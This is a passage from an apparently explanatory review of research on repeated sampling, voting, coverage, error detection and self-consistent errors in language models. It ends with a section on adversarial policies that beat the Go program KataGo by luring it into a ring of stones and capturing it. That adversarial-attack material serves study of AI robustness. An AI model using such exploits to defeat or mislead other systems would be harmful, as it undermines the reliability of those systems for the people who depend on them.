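Newer models pass some of these tests. On the 64 puzzles with simple answers, o3 no longer lost accuracy, scoring 73% on the originals and 75% on the easy versions. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of the altered riddles right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 30.1% and GPT-5.4 got 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reproduced as many of the original riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, so a model can memorise a riddle without repeating its answer when the riddle is altered. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, and using it might have improved the other models' scores.

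Progress on images is uneven. GPT-5 counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 84.72% of the time, but it counted the legs on animals with an extra leg correctly only 4.76% of the time. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model trained specifically to count, scored 74.36% on those animals. The *CounterCount* results come from runs without extended reasoning. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open models, average accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.8 percentage points. *CounterCount* includes models from mid-2026, the newest in these tests, and later ones may do better.

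A model can also score better on an old test because it was trained on the test's questions. Malek and colleagues published their altered puzzles online, where developers may collect them as training data. A later model could then solve the chameleon puzzle with 15 purple chameleons because its training data included that version as well as the original. To rule this out, researchers need to write new alterations for each generation of models.

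## Sampling records: whether any attempt succeeds

Ten attempts at a riddle can show that a model tends to repeat a mistake. But if the model answers correctly only once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts have less than a 10% chance of including a correct answer. Finding rare correct answers takes hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problem. Most records of that size cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can grade every attempt.

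### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* collected up to 10,000 attempts per problem in 2024, and coverage rose with the number of attempts for almost every model. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, the tiny open model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. Models from the same family needed roughly the same multiple of attempts to get from one level of coverage to another, so a weaker model's curve looked like a stronger model's curve shifted toward more attempts.

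The most practical result came from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues reported in software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. These results depend on already having tests for each issue, which a developer with a new bug may not have.

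High coverage doesn't always mean that the model could solve the problems. The answer to a MATH problem is often a short number, and *Large Language Monkeys* counted any attempt with the right final answer as correct. Over many attempts, Pythia-160M may therefore have guessed some answers correctly. To check for lucky guesses by a stronger model, the researchers read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the expected answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Over 90% of the solutions used valid reasoning. On the problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 12 solutions were valid, excluding those with a faulty answer key. The check did not cover Pythia-160M or the harder MATH problems.

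### Coverage and voting on the same attempts

In 2026, Bay and Yearick reanalysed these attempts to compare coverage with voting. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 77% of single attempts right. Its voting accuracy levelled off at 87%, while its coverage reached 100% with 10,000 attempts. For about one problem in eight, the model produced the correct answer, but another answer was more common.

The difference was larger for a weaker model on harder problems. Bay and Yearick also analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. About 27% of single attempts were correct. The vote reached 45% after about 64 attempts and then hardly improved, while coverage rose to 88%.

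These figures contradict the strong claim that, as a general rule, a model that fails once will keep failing. In the MATH-500 record, 73% of attempts failed, but the model solved all but 12% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. That 12% accounts for about a sixth of the failed attempts. The rest were on problems the model did solve, so a user with a perfect checker could have recovered from most first failures. On GSM8K, such a user could have recovered from all of them.

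The strong form is also wrong about voting, which raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on GSM8K and by 18 on MATH-500. Some of that gain came from problems with a low success rate. The 1B model got only 20% of the MATH-500 problems right more than half the time, but voting got 45% right because the wrong answers to many problems were scattered enough for the correct one to get the most votes. On another 43% of the problems, the model found the correct answer at least once but the vote returned a wrong one, and more votes would not have helped. A scoring model didn't solve this either. In the 2024 record for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, while the largest gain from voting, a scoring model or a combination of the two was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

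Attempts at the same problem also tended to succeed or fail together, as the theory predicts. Bay and Yearick put the correlation ρ between them at 0.47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and 0.48 on MATH. At that level of correlation, 10,000 attempts at one problem give only about as much information about the model's average accuracy as two attempts at separate problems.

These results all come from familiar types of problems. Textbooks and websites contain a lot of school and competition mathematics, and GSM8K and MATH were public for years before Meta trained these models, so the training data may even have included some of the test problems. We would expect high coverage if pretraining had covered the necessary skills, so these results don't show whether extra attempts would also succeed on problems that require skills missing from the training data.

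### Why "never solved" is hard to establish

If a model has never solved a problem, its success rate θ on that problem may be zero or just low. By the 3/n rule, 128 straight failures show only that θ is probably below 2.3%. If θ is 0.5%, the model will fail 128 times in a row 53% of the time, and a second batch of 128 attempts will then have a 47% chance of at least one success.

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They selected 1,000 difficult mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, had failed to solve in 128 attempts. With the same settings, the model solved 19.0% of these problems when given another 128 attempts at each. To check that this result was not just luck, they drew 1,280 new attempts per problem and estimated that the model would solve 19.5% in a batch of 128. On 1,382 problems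 selected in the same way from a second collection, the model solved 11.3% in a fresh batch.

Some of these successes could be grading errors. The same Qwen model graded the attempts by comparing each answer with the answer key. Only 0.23% of the fresh attempts at the 1,000 problems counted as correct, so if the grader wrongly accepted one answer in a thousand, those errors would account for more than two fifths of the successes. The same error rate would matter much less if the model got a quarter of its attempts right.

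Errors in the answer key can have the opposite effect. In the 2024 record, Llama-3-70B-Instruct left only one GSM8K problem unsolved after 10,000 attempts, and the key's answer to that problem was wrong. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key, so it was credited with solving the problem. Programming tests have similar faults. *Large Language Monkeys* found that, for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could pass and fail the same code on different runs. A wrong program may eventually pass such tests if the model submits it often enough.

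Whether a model ever solves a problem also depends on the sampling settings and the prompt. Some software samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. If that share is 50%, the model can never produce a correct solution that needs a token outside it, however many attempts the user makes. Labiad and colleagues found that an earlier method for guiding attempts with hints had beaten plain resampling only because the comparison used this 50% limit. With a 95% limit and a higher temperature, plain resampling did slightly better than the hints in nearly every comparison.

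They then improved the hints by training a 7B model to list up to ten ideas for each problem, such as a theorem to apply, and divided the same 128 attempts among those ideas. With these hints, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 39.2% of the 1,000 problems, up from 19.0%. General advice, such as working backwards from the result, raised the share solved only to 22.6%, and hints written for a different problem raised it to 23.9%. Only 0.44% of the hints gave away the answer. For many of these problems, the 32B model could carry out a solution but rarely chose the right approach without help, so a long run of failures with one prompt is weak evidence that a problem is beyond the model.

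### Coverage after reinforcement learning

Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. This usually raises the success rate of a single attempt. It is less clear whether the trained model can solve any problem that the original model could not solve with enough attempts, and training may even leave it unable to solve some problems that it could solve before.

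Two studies measured coverage before and after such training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems and tested it on olympiad problems from OlympiadBench and undergraduate problems from MinervaMath. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table shows the share of problems solved, with Zhou's results averaged over three training runs.

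| Test problems | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench and MinervaMath (average) | 26.5% | 37.7% | 79.7% | 70.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 10.2% | 25.1% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| MATH-500 | 34.5% | 74.1% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

Training made single attempts much better in every case, but coverage clearly fell only in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Zhou also describes the Omni-MATH result as a loss of coverage, but the drop of 0.8 percentage points is about the size of the variation between his training runs. With 64 attempts, the trained model was still ahead, at 60.8% against 57.8%. On these figures, the trained model is the better choice for a few dozen attempts, and the untrained one catches up only with many more attempts.

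Yuan and colleagues also tracked individual problems on three tests, adding the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Before training, the model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. After training, it solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

The 38 problems do not necessarily show new abilities, because a fresh batch from the untrained model would also have solved some of those 265 problems by chance, just as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 19% of the problems it had failed before. Yuan and colleagues therefore counted the successes on each problem. If training had not changed θ and the two batches contained c successes in total, the probability that all c fell in the second batch would be slightly under 1 in 2^c, or about 3% for five successes. Only three of the 38 problems had five or more correct attempts after training,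 so at most a few of them are convincing evidence of a new ability.

The losses are much harder to explain by chance. If training had changed nothing, the two batches would be interchangeable, and of the 190 problems that changed status, about 95 should have gone from unsolved to solved and about 95 from solved to unsolved. Instead, 38 became solved and 152 became unsolved, so this training made the model less likely to solve some problems that it had solved before. θ may still be above zero on some of them, since the tests before and after training used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, and a higher one might have recovered some of the lost problems.

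Both papers trace the problem to how few attempts the model makes during training. With eight attempts at a problem where θ is 1%, the model gets none right 92% of the time, so training has no correct solution to reinforce. Updates for easier problems change the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer. Zhou develops this idea in a simplified model with one correct and one incorrect kind of solution. Yuan and colleagues add that most updates go to problems where coverage can barely improve. If a model gets one attempt in eight right, it is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts, so raising its success rate improves single-attempt accuracy but not coverage.

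Changing which problems receive updates can avoid the loss of coverage. When Yuan and colleagues concentrated training on problems with few or no successes in eight attempts, single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 28.5% to 37.1% and coverage stayed at 78.5%. On MinervaMath, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 37.1% and coverage barely changed. Zhou kept the model close to its original behavior on problems it had failed in all eight initial attempts, and coverage on Omni-MATH rose to 73.0%. Zhang, Neubig and Yue had found in their word-problem experiment that training on problems just beyond the original range extended coverage, while training on familiar ones did not. Whether coverage falls seems to depend on how developers train the model. The two 2026 studies each tested a single 7B model from the Qwen2.5 family, and larger models may behave differently.

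### When the checker makes mistakes

Coverage measures how often a perfect checker would find a correct attempt. Even a fairly accurate real checker can do much worse when correct attempts are rare. For example, the earlier test suite passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If θ is 0.01, then out of 10,000 attempts it accepts all 100 correct ones and about 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted attempts are correct.

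A larger budget doesn't solve this, because a retry loop stops as soon as the checker accepts an attempt. In this example that takes about 17 attempts on average, while the first correct attempt takes 100. For 90% of accepted attempts to be correct, the checker could accept at most about one in 900 wrong attempts. This limit depends on θ, and at θ = 0.5 it would be one in nine.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* measured such mistakes on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. It used the original tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program also turned every number into a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals. A gap like this in the tests is worse than a random checking error because the tests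 will accept the same bug every time the model repeats it.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the original tests accepted 25% of the wrong programs. The paper summarizes the tasks as 58% easy ones, where each attempt is correct with probability θ = 0.87, and 42% hard ones, where θ = 0.13. With these figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests and the second passes, the second is correct 58% of the time. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third is correct 42% of the time. The percentage falls because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and most programs that pass on hard tasks are wrong.

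The best limit on attempts then depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, these figures imply that the user should give up after two attempts, even ignoring the computation each attempt takes. In tests with the actual programs, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

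Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but were wrong. For some of them, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. Much of this effect came from tasks with poor tests, and the results may differ for tests that a model writes itself. Proof checkers largely avoid the problem because they don't accept invalid proofs. A model with a 1% success rate just requires many attempts when a proof checker verifies its answers, but when ordinary software tests are used instead, the accepted answers can be untrustworthy.

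Faulty tests can also make the better program look wrong. The same paper compared models on a second set of programming tasks and had to leave out 28 of them, because every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set of tests. The main cause was a bug in how the larger set handled big numbers. If the paper had not checked for this, the tasks would have looked like problems that no model could solve.

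### Difficulty without a record of familiarity

These records show clearly how success rates vary between problems, but they rarely measure how close each problem is to the model's training data. A success rate of 1% could mean that the training data barely covered the topic or that the solution is long and easy to get wrong. Zhou sorts problems into four groups, from "solved easy" to "out of reach", using only the untrained model's success rate. This grouping is useful for studying what training does to rare solutions, but using it to measure unfamiliarity would be circular, because the groups are defined by the success rates that unfamiliarity is supposed to explain.

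Labiad and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed 128 times. Llama got 6.2% of single attempts right, compared with 0.23% for Qwen. Some of the problems were therefore much harder for Qwen than for Llama, which could reflect a difference in their training data. But Llama is also about twice as large, and any other model would have an advantage on problems chosen because Qwen had failed them.

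The models in these records all date from 2024 or earlier. Current models solve most of GSM8K and MATH on the first attempt, so the records do not show which problems models cannot solve today. The arithmetic that separates coverage from voting also applies to new models, but the curves will flatten at different levels.

*Large Language Monkeys* reports an exception that is the best candidate for a failure caused by unfamiliarity. Eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Size alone can't explain this, because Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the problems with far fewer parameters than the largest Pythia model. *Large Language Monkeys* speculates that Pythia's training data contained less code. But Gemma also trained on far more text overall, and a working program is much harder to produce by luck than the short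 answers on MATH, where Pythia-160M scored 57%. Testing the code explanation would require two models whose training differed only in the amount of code, and thousands of attempts from each.

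## Sampling records: whether wrong attempts agree

Without a checker, a user can only compare the attempts with one another, so whether the wrong ones agree can matter more than how many there are. If the user picks the most common of ten answers, two matching correct answers are enough when the eight wrong ones all differ, but four correct answers lose to six wrong ones that match.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

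Letters and numbers are easy to compare, but free text can express the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used a language model to judge whether any two answers logically implied each other. Answers that did so went into the same group. They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculated the semantic entropy,

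SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups c,

where P(c) is group c's share of the total probability. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group works about as well. Semantic entropy is then 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split five to five, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

High semantic entropy predicts errors fairly well. Its average AUROC was 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, meaning a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers had an AUROC of 0.69.

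Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. In one example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one whose name differs by a single letter. They attribute such errors to missing knowledge and warn that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong. They say consistent errors can come from misconceptions in the training data or from systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. Semantic entropy may therefore miss the error when a model applies a familiar method to an unfamiliar input where that method doesn't work.

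### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the kind of error that semantic entropy is likely to miss. For each question, they took the model's answer at a temperature of 0 and drew 15 more at 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They called every other error inconsistent, even if 14 of the 15 samples repeated it.

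Nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Larger models thus made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes were self-consistent, so comparing samples would not reveal them.

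The totals do not show whether large and small models repeat errors on the same questions. A larger model may learn the right answer to some questions but give the same wrong answer each time to others, where a smaller model's answers varied.

A self-consistent error doesn't prove that θ is zero either. A model that gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving it in all 15 samples.

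The low temperature probably inflates the count as well. For a one-token answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a wrong answer has a 90% probability and there is only one alternative, its probability rises to about 99%, and its chance of filling all 15 samples rises from 21% to 83%. *HACK* (2025), a paper on errors that models make with high certainty, tested Mistral models and found such errors at both temperatures, but more at 0.5.

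### What the detectors miss

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different detectors separate wrong answers from correct ones. They built two test sets of the same size, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal signals as input.

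| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a second model's | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The drop to 0.46 for semantic entropy almost follows from its definition. An error that repeats in every sample has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value. At best, such an error ties with an equally consistent correct answer, and it looks more reliable than any correct answer that varies. Since AUROC counts a tie as half a success, it can't rise much above 0.5. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the four models and both question sets.

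The results for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't compare samples. The score for average token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, so a model's own probabilities are much less useful for detecting repeated errors than inconsistent ones. The probe's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so the model's internal signals still differ between repeated errors and correct answers, but less clearly than for inconsistent errors.

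To improve on this, Tan and colleagues fed the question and the first model's answer into a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal signals. The combined score is

(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two probes' scores and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on validation data. With Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC on Llama's self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on SciQ, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

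The method relies on different models making different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B also made that error consistently in only 9.6% of cases. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that two models can accept the same false claim.

Part of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B assessed answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, which gives the smaller model's signals no weight. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 and 0.845, so that is probably not the whole explanation. The method also needs labelled examples and access to the models' internal signals, which users of closed models usually lack.

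### Reasoning switched on and off

Tan and colleagues leave open why models repeat errors. Comparing different models can't easily answer this, because they differ in size, training data and finetuning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead compared each open Qwen3 model with extended reasoning turned on and off, which doesn't change the weights. Althoubi sampled eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, using the 8B and 32B versions with both settings.

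Althoubi's collision index measures how often wrong attempts agree. For one problem with n wrong attempts, of which nₐ give the particular wrong answer a, it is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers.

Agreement among wrong attempts is the probability that two of them, picked at random, give the same answer. It is undefined when there are fewer than two wrong attempts.

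Suppose the answer to a problem is 7, and a model gets it right in three of eight attempts. If the five wrong attempts give 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, then C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and 12 wins the vote by four to three. If the five wrong attempts instead give 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20, then C = (2 + 2 + 0) / 20 = 0.2, and 7 wins.

Turning reasoning on raised the average collision index in all ten comparisons, one for each model size on each benchmark. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8B model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32B model. The index is higher on GPQA partly because each question has only three wrong options, so errors spread evenly across them would still agree a third of the time.

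Because the models made fewer errors with reasoning on, the two settings' averages came from different problems. The remaining errors might have been on harder problems that tend to lead to one particular mistake. To check this, Althoubi kept only the problems on which each setting produced at least two wrong attempts. Nine comparisons still had enough problems, and all nine showed the same effect, with a median rise of 0.12, compared with 0.13 before the restriction.

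Most of these nine comparisons use few problems, and only four show an effect clearly distinguishable from zero on their own. All nine come from two sets of weights. The direction of the effect is well supported for Qwen3, but its size is uncertain.

The rise in agreement among wrong answers did little harm to voting, because reasoning also left far fewer problems on which wrong answers could decide the vote. Errors can do so only when the model is wrong often enough, so Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were correct. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%.

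Althoubi also looked at problems in this group where at least one attempt was correct, adding models from two other families. Voting found the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for models using reasoning and 14.4% for those not using it. A lower rate with reasoning is expected if concentrated errors make voting less effective, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 without. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the models using reasoning had fewer errors to correct, so they gained less. Reasoning helped far more than voting. The 8B model got 94.8% of first attempts right with reasoning, compared with 89.4% from a vote of eight without it.

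### How often agreement is misplaced

Agreement can be useful evidence of correctness even when most errors occur in answers that agree. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. The study altered each question, for example by rewording it or reordering the options, rather than sampling repeatedly on the same input, and scored the answers' consistency from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 errors, 60% had a score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

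However, most correct answers were also consistent. Based on the published counts, answers scoring at least 0.8 were wrong 5.8% of the time, while the rest were wrong 34% of the time. A user who accepted only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the wrong answers would still be among those accepted.

Agreement was a much less reliable sign of a correct answer on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 36% of those. GPT-4.1 reached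 that level more often, but its majority answers were no more accurate overall (48% correct, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 mini).

Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every model and prompt combination that Ding tested, but the rank correlations were only weak to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was always stronger on AIME than on GPQA. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary much more than on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options.

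Samples can also agree because of where an answer appears among the options. Ding shuffled the options for 48 GPQA questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The model chose D only about 16% of the time both before and after shuffling, even though D was correct for a quarter of the questions in the original order. Some of the samples therefore agreed because the model picks certain letters more often, regardless of whether the subject is unfamiliar. The test was small, and the margins of error for the two accuracies overlap.

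Ding's main dataset is also weak because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and because some GPQA questions seem to have wrong answer keys. Ding later repeated part of the study with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did at the same accuracy. Position bias probably doesn't explain Althoubi's results, because on mathematics problems without answer options, reasoning also made errors more concentrated.

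Position bias isn't universal either. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and found no significant change in accuracy for eight reasoning models. Ku also concludes that the strongest models typically repeat a wrong answer in all five samples, which would explain why voting raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points.

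Ku's figures for GPT-5, however, suggest that its errors did not all agree. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 of 1,037 questions, and a vote among five answers corrected 18 of them. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 percentage points because there were so few errors to correct. As in Althoubi's comparison, when a model is already highly accurate, a small gain from voting is poor evidence that its errors agree.

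### Can confidence pick out the right attempt?

The GPQA experiment in which voting lowered accuracy on most questions also shows how little agreement can reveal about weaker models. Bahuguna sorted the 198 questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer:

| Share giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B, answer correct | Llama-3-8B, answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
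| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was a useful sign for Qwen, although almost half of the answers were still wrong. It made no clear difference for Llama, whose single attempts were barely better than guessing. Llama's accuracy was slightly lower in the highest-agreement band, but that band contains only 35 of its questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

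Bahuguna then used agreement to decide when to take a larger vote. The system drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. For Qwen, this gave 36.8% accuracy with about 40 samples per question on average, compared with 36.9% from always voting over 64. Checking agreement therefore saved computation but didn't improve the answers. Similarly, in a simulation by Ding, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

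Bahuguna found that Qwen was not detectably more confident in correct attempts than in wrong attempts at the same question, which gives no reason to trust its most confident attempt. The measure of confidence was how much more probable Qwen's chosen letter was than the next most probable option. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable.

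The model's written reasoning probably determines the answer before the model writes the answer letter. If so, the differences between attempts arise in the reasoning, and the final token's probability mostly measures how strongly that reasoning favors one option.

Bahuguna could not explain why agreement was such a poor guide on these questions. Althoubi suggests that reasoning concentrates the errors, but this can't explain Bahuguna's results, because neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3-8B is a reasoning model.

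### Why agreement does not reveal the cause

None of these benchmarks isolates unfamiliar inputs. TriviaQA and MATH-500 cover material that is common in training data. GPQA is difficult, but its question writers made the wrong options plausible, and many samples may choose the same one for that reason. Althoubi calls four of the five benchmarks "out-of-domain" only because the study fitted its confidence measures on MATH-500. The label does not describe what Qwen3 saw in training.

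New questions aren't necessarily unfamiliar either. Ku's main test was an LSAT from April 2025, after all eight models' training data had been collected. The six larger models still got 92% to 100% of the questions right, presumably because their training had covered the necessary skills.

Difficulty can also produce consistent failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined whether AI agents behave the same way each time they attempt a task. On easy tasks, consistent behavior went with higher accuracy for three of the four models. On hard tasks, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behavior ended in an answer scored wrong, although the paper counts only about 70% of those as true consistent errors. It identifies difficulty as a confounder in the link between consistency and correctness.

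A widespread misconception in the training data would look the same in all these records, even though the model had trained on the topic extensively. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions and biases from later training as possible causes of self-consistent errors.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) shows how a misleading pattern in training data can make wrong attempts agree. The researchers built training data in which certain family names tended to go with particular personal attributes. Models trained on these data made consistent, confident errors that detectors missed. Such a model may know nothing about the person in question, but its attempts agree because it has learned the association with the name too well. Unfamiliarity and a misleading pattern can both contribute to the same error.

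The effect of model size is weak evidence that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions rather than missing facts. Larger models generally retain more facts, so errors due to missing knowledge should become rarer as models grow. In Tan and colleagues' tests, inconsistent errors did become rarer, but self-consistent errors did not. The evidence is weak because a missing fact can also produce repeated errors if the model's guess strongly favours one answer.

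To separate these causes, researchers need a record of what the model saw in training. Althoubi's study includes Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Researchers could count how often the subject of each question appears in those data, then compare the collision index for similarly difficult questions about rare and common subjects.

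## Observed failures in Go programs and driverless cars

If a Go program learns by playing against itself, its developers can test directly whether a gap in training causes a failure, because they can start some training games from any position. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

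In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, but it beat KataGo by exploiting one weakness.

### A ring of stones

The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, which links KataGo's own stones into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In the game that Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move as late as move 189. They think a player with only a few months' experience might have found it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before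 the capture.

To test whether the ring itself caused the misjudgement, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in such positions. This broke the ring but left the best move the same and the score almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently, so the difficulty of the position can't explain the error.

### More search with the same network

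KataGo's network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The program then searches ahead in steps called visits. Each visit follows a promising line of moves to a new position, where the network makes another estimate. The search uses this estimate to update the average for each position along the line, and uses the averages to decide which line to follow next.

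Wang and colleagues tested the ring attack against KataGo with different amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already estimated to be much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

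A new game against the same opponent is one of two things in this experiment that resemble a repeated draw. Without search, KataGo lost 1,000 games in a row, which by the 3/n rule puts its chance of winning below about 0.3%. With 10 million visits it won 28% of its games, so it would win at least one of ten games about 96% of the time. The strong claim that retrying never works is therefore false even here, though a player in a real match can't replay the game until it wins.

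The other is a visit within a single move. Each visit evaluates a different position, so visits are not exact redraws, and search should reveal more than resampling does. But the same network evaluates every position, and most positions a few moves ahead still contain the ring, so averaging leaves the shared error in place, as it did with the Fermi estimates. Wang and colleagues note that unlimited search would never make a mistake. Search can correct the error by following the moves as far as the capture, but the network's estimates also determine which moves the search examines.

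The adversary also learned to set longer traps. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of its wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 wins by a more fully trained adversary against KataGo with 10 million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in the first group and 8.4 moves after in the second.

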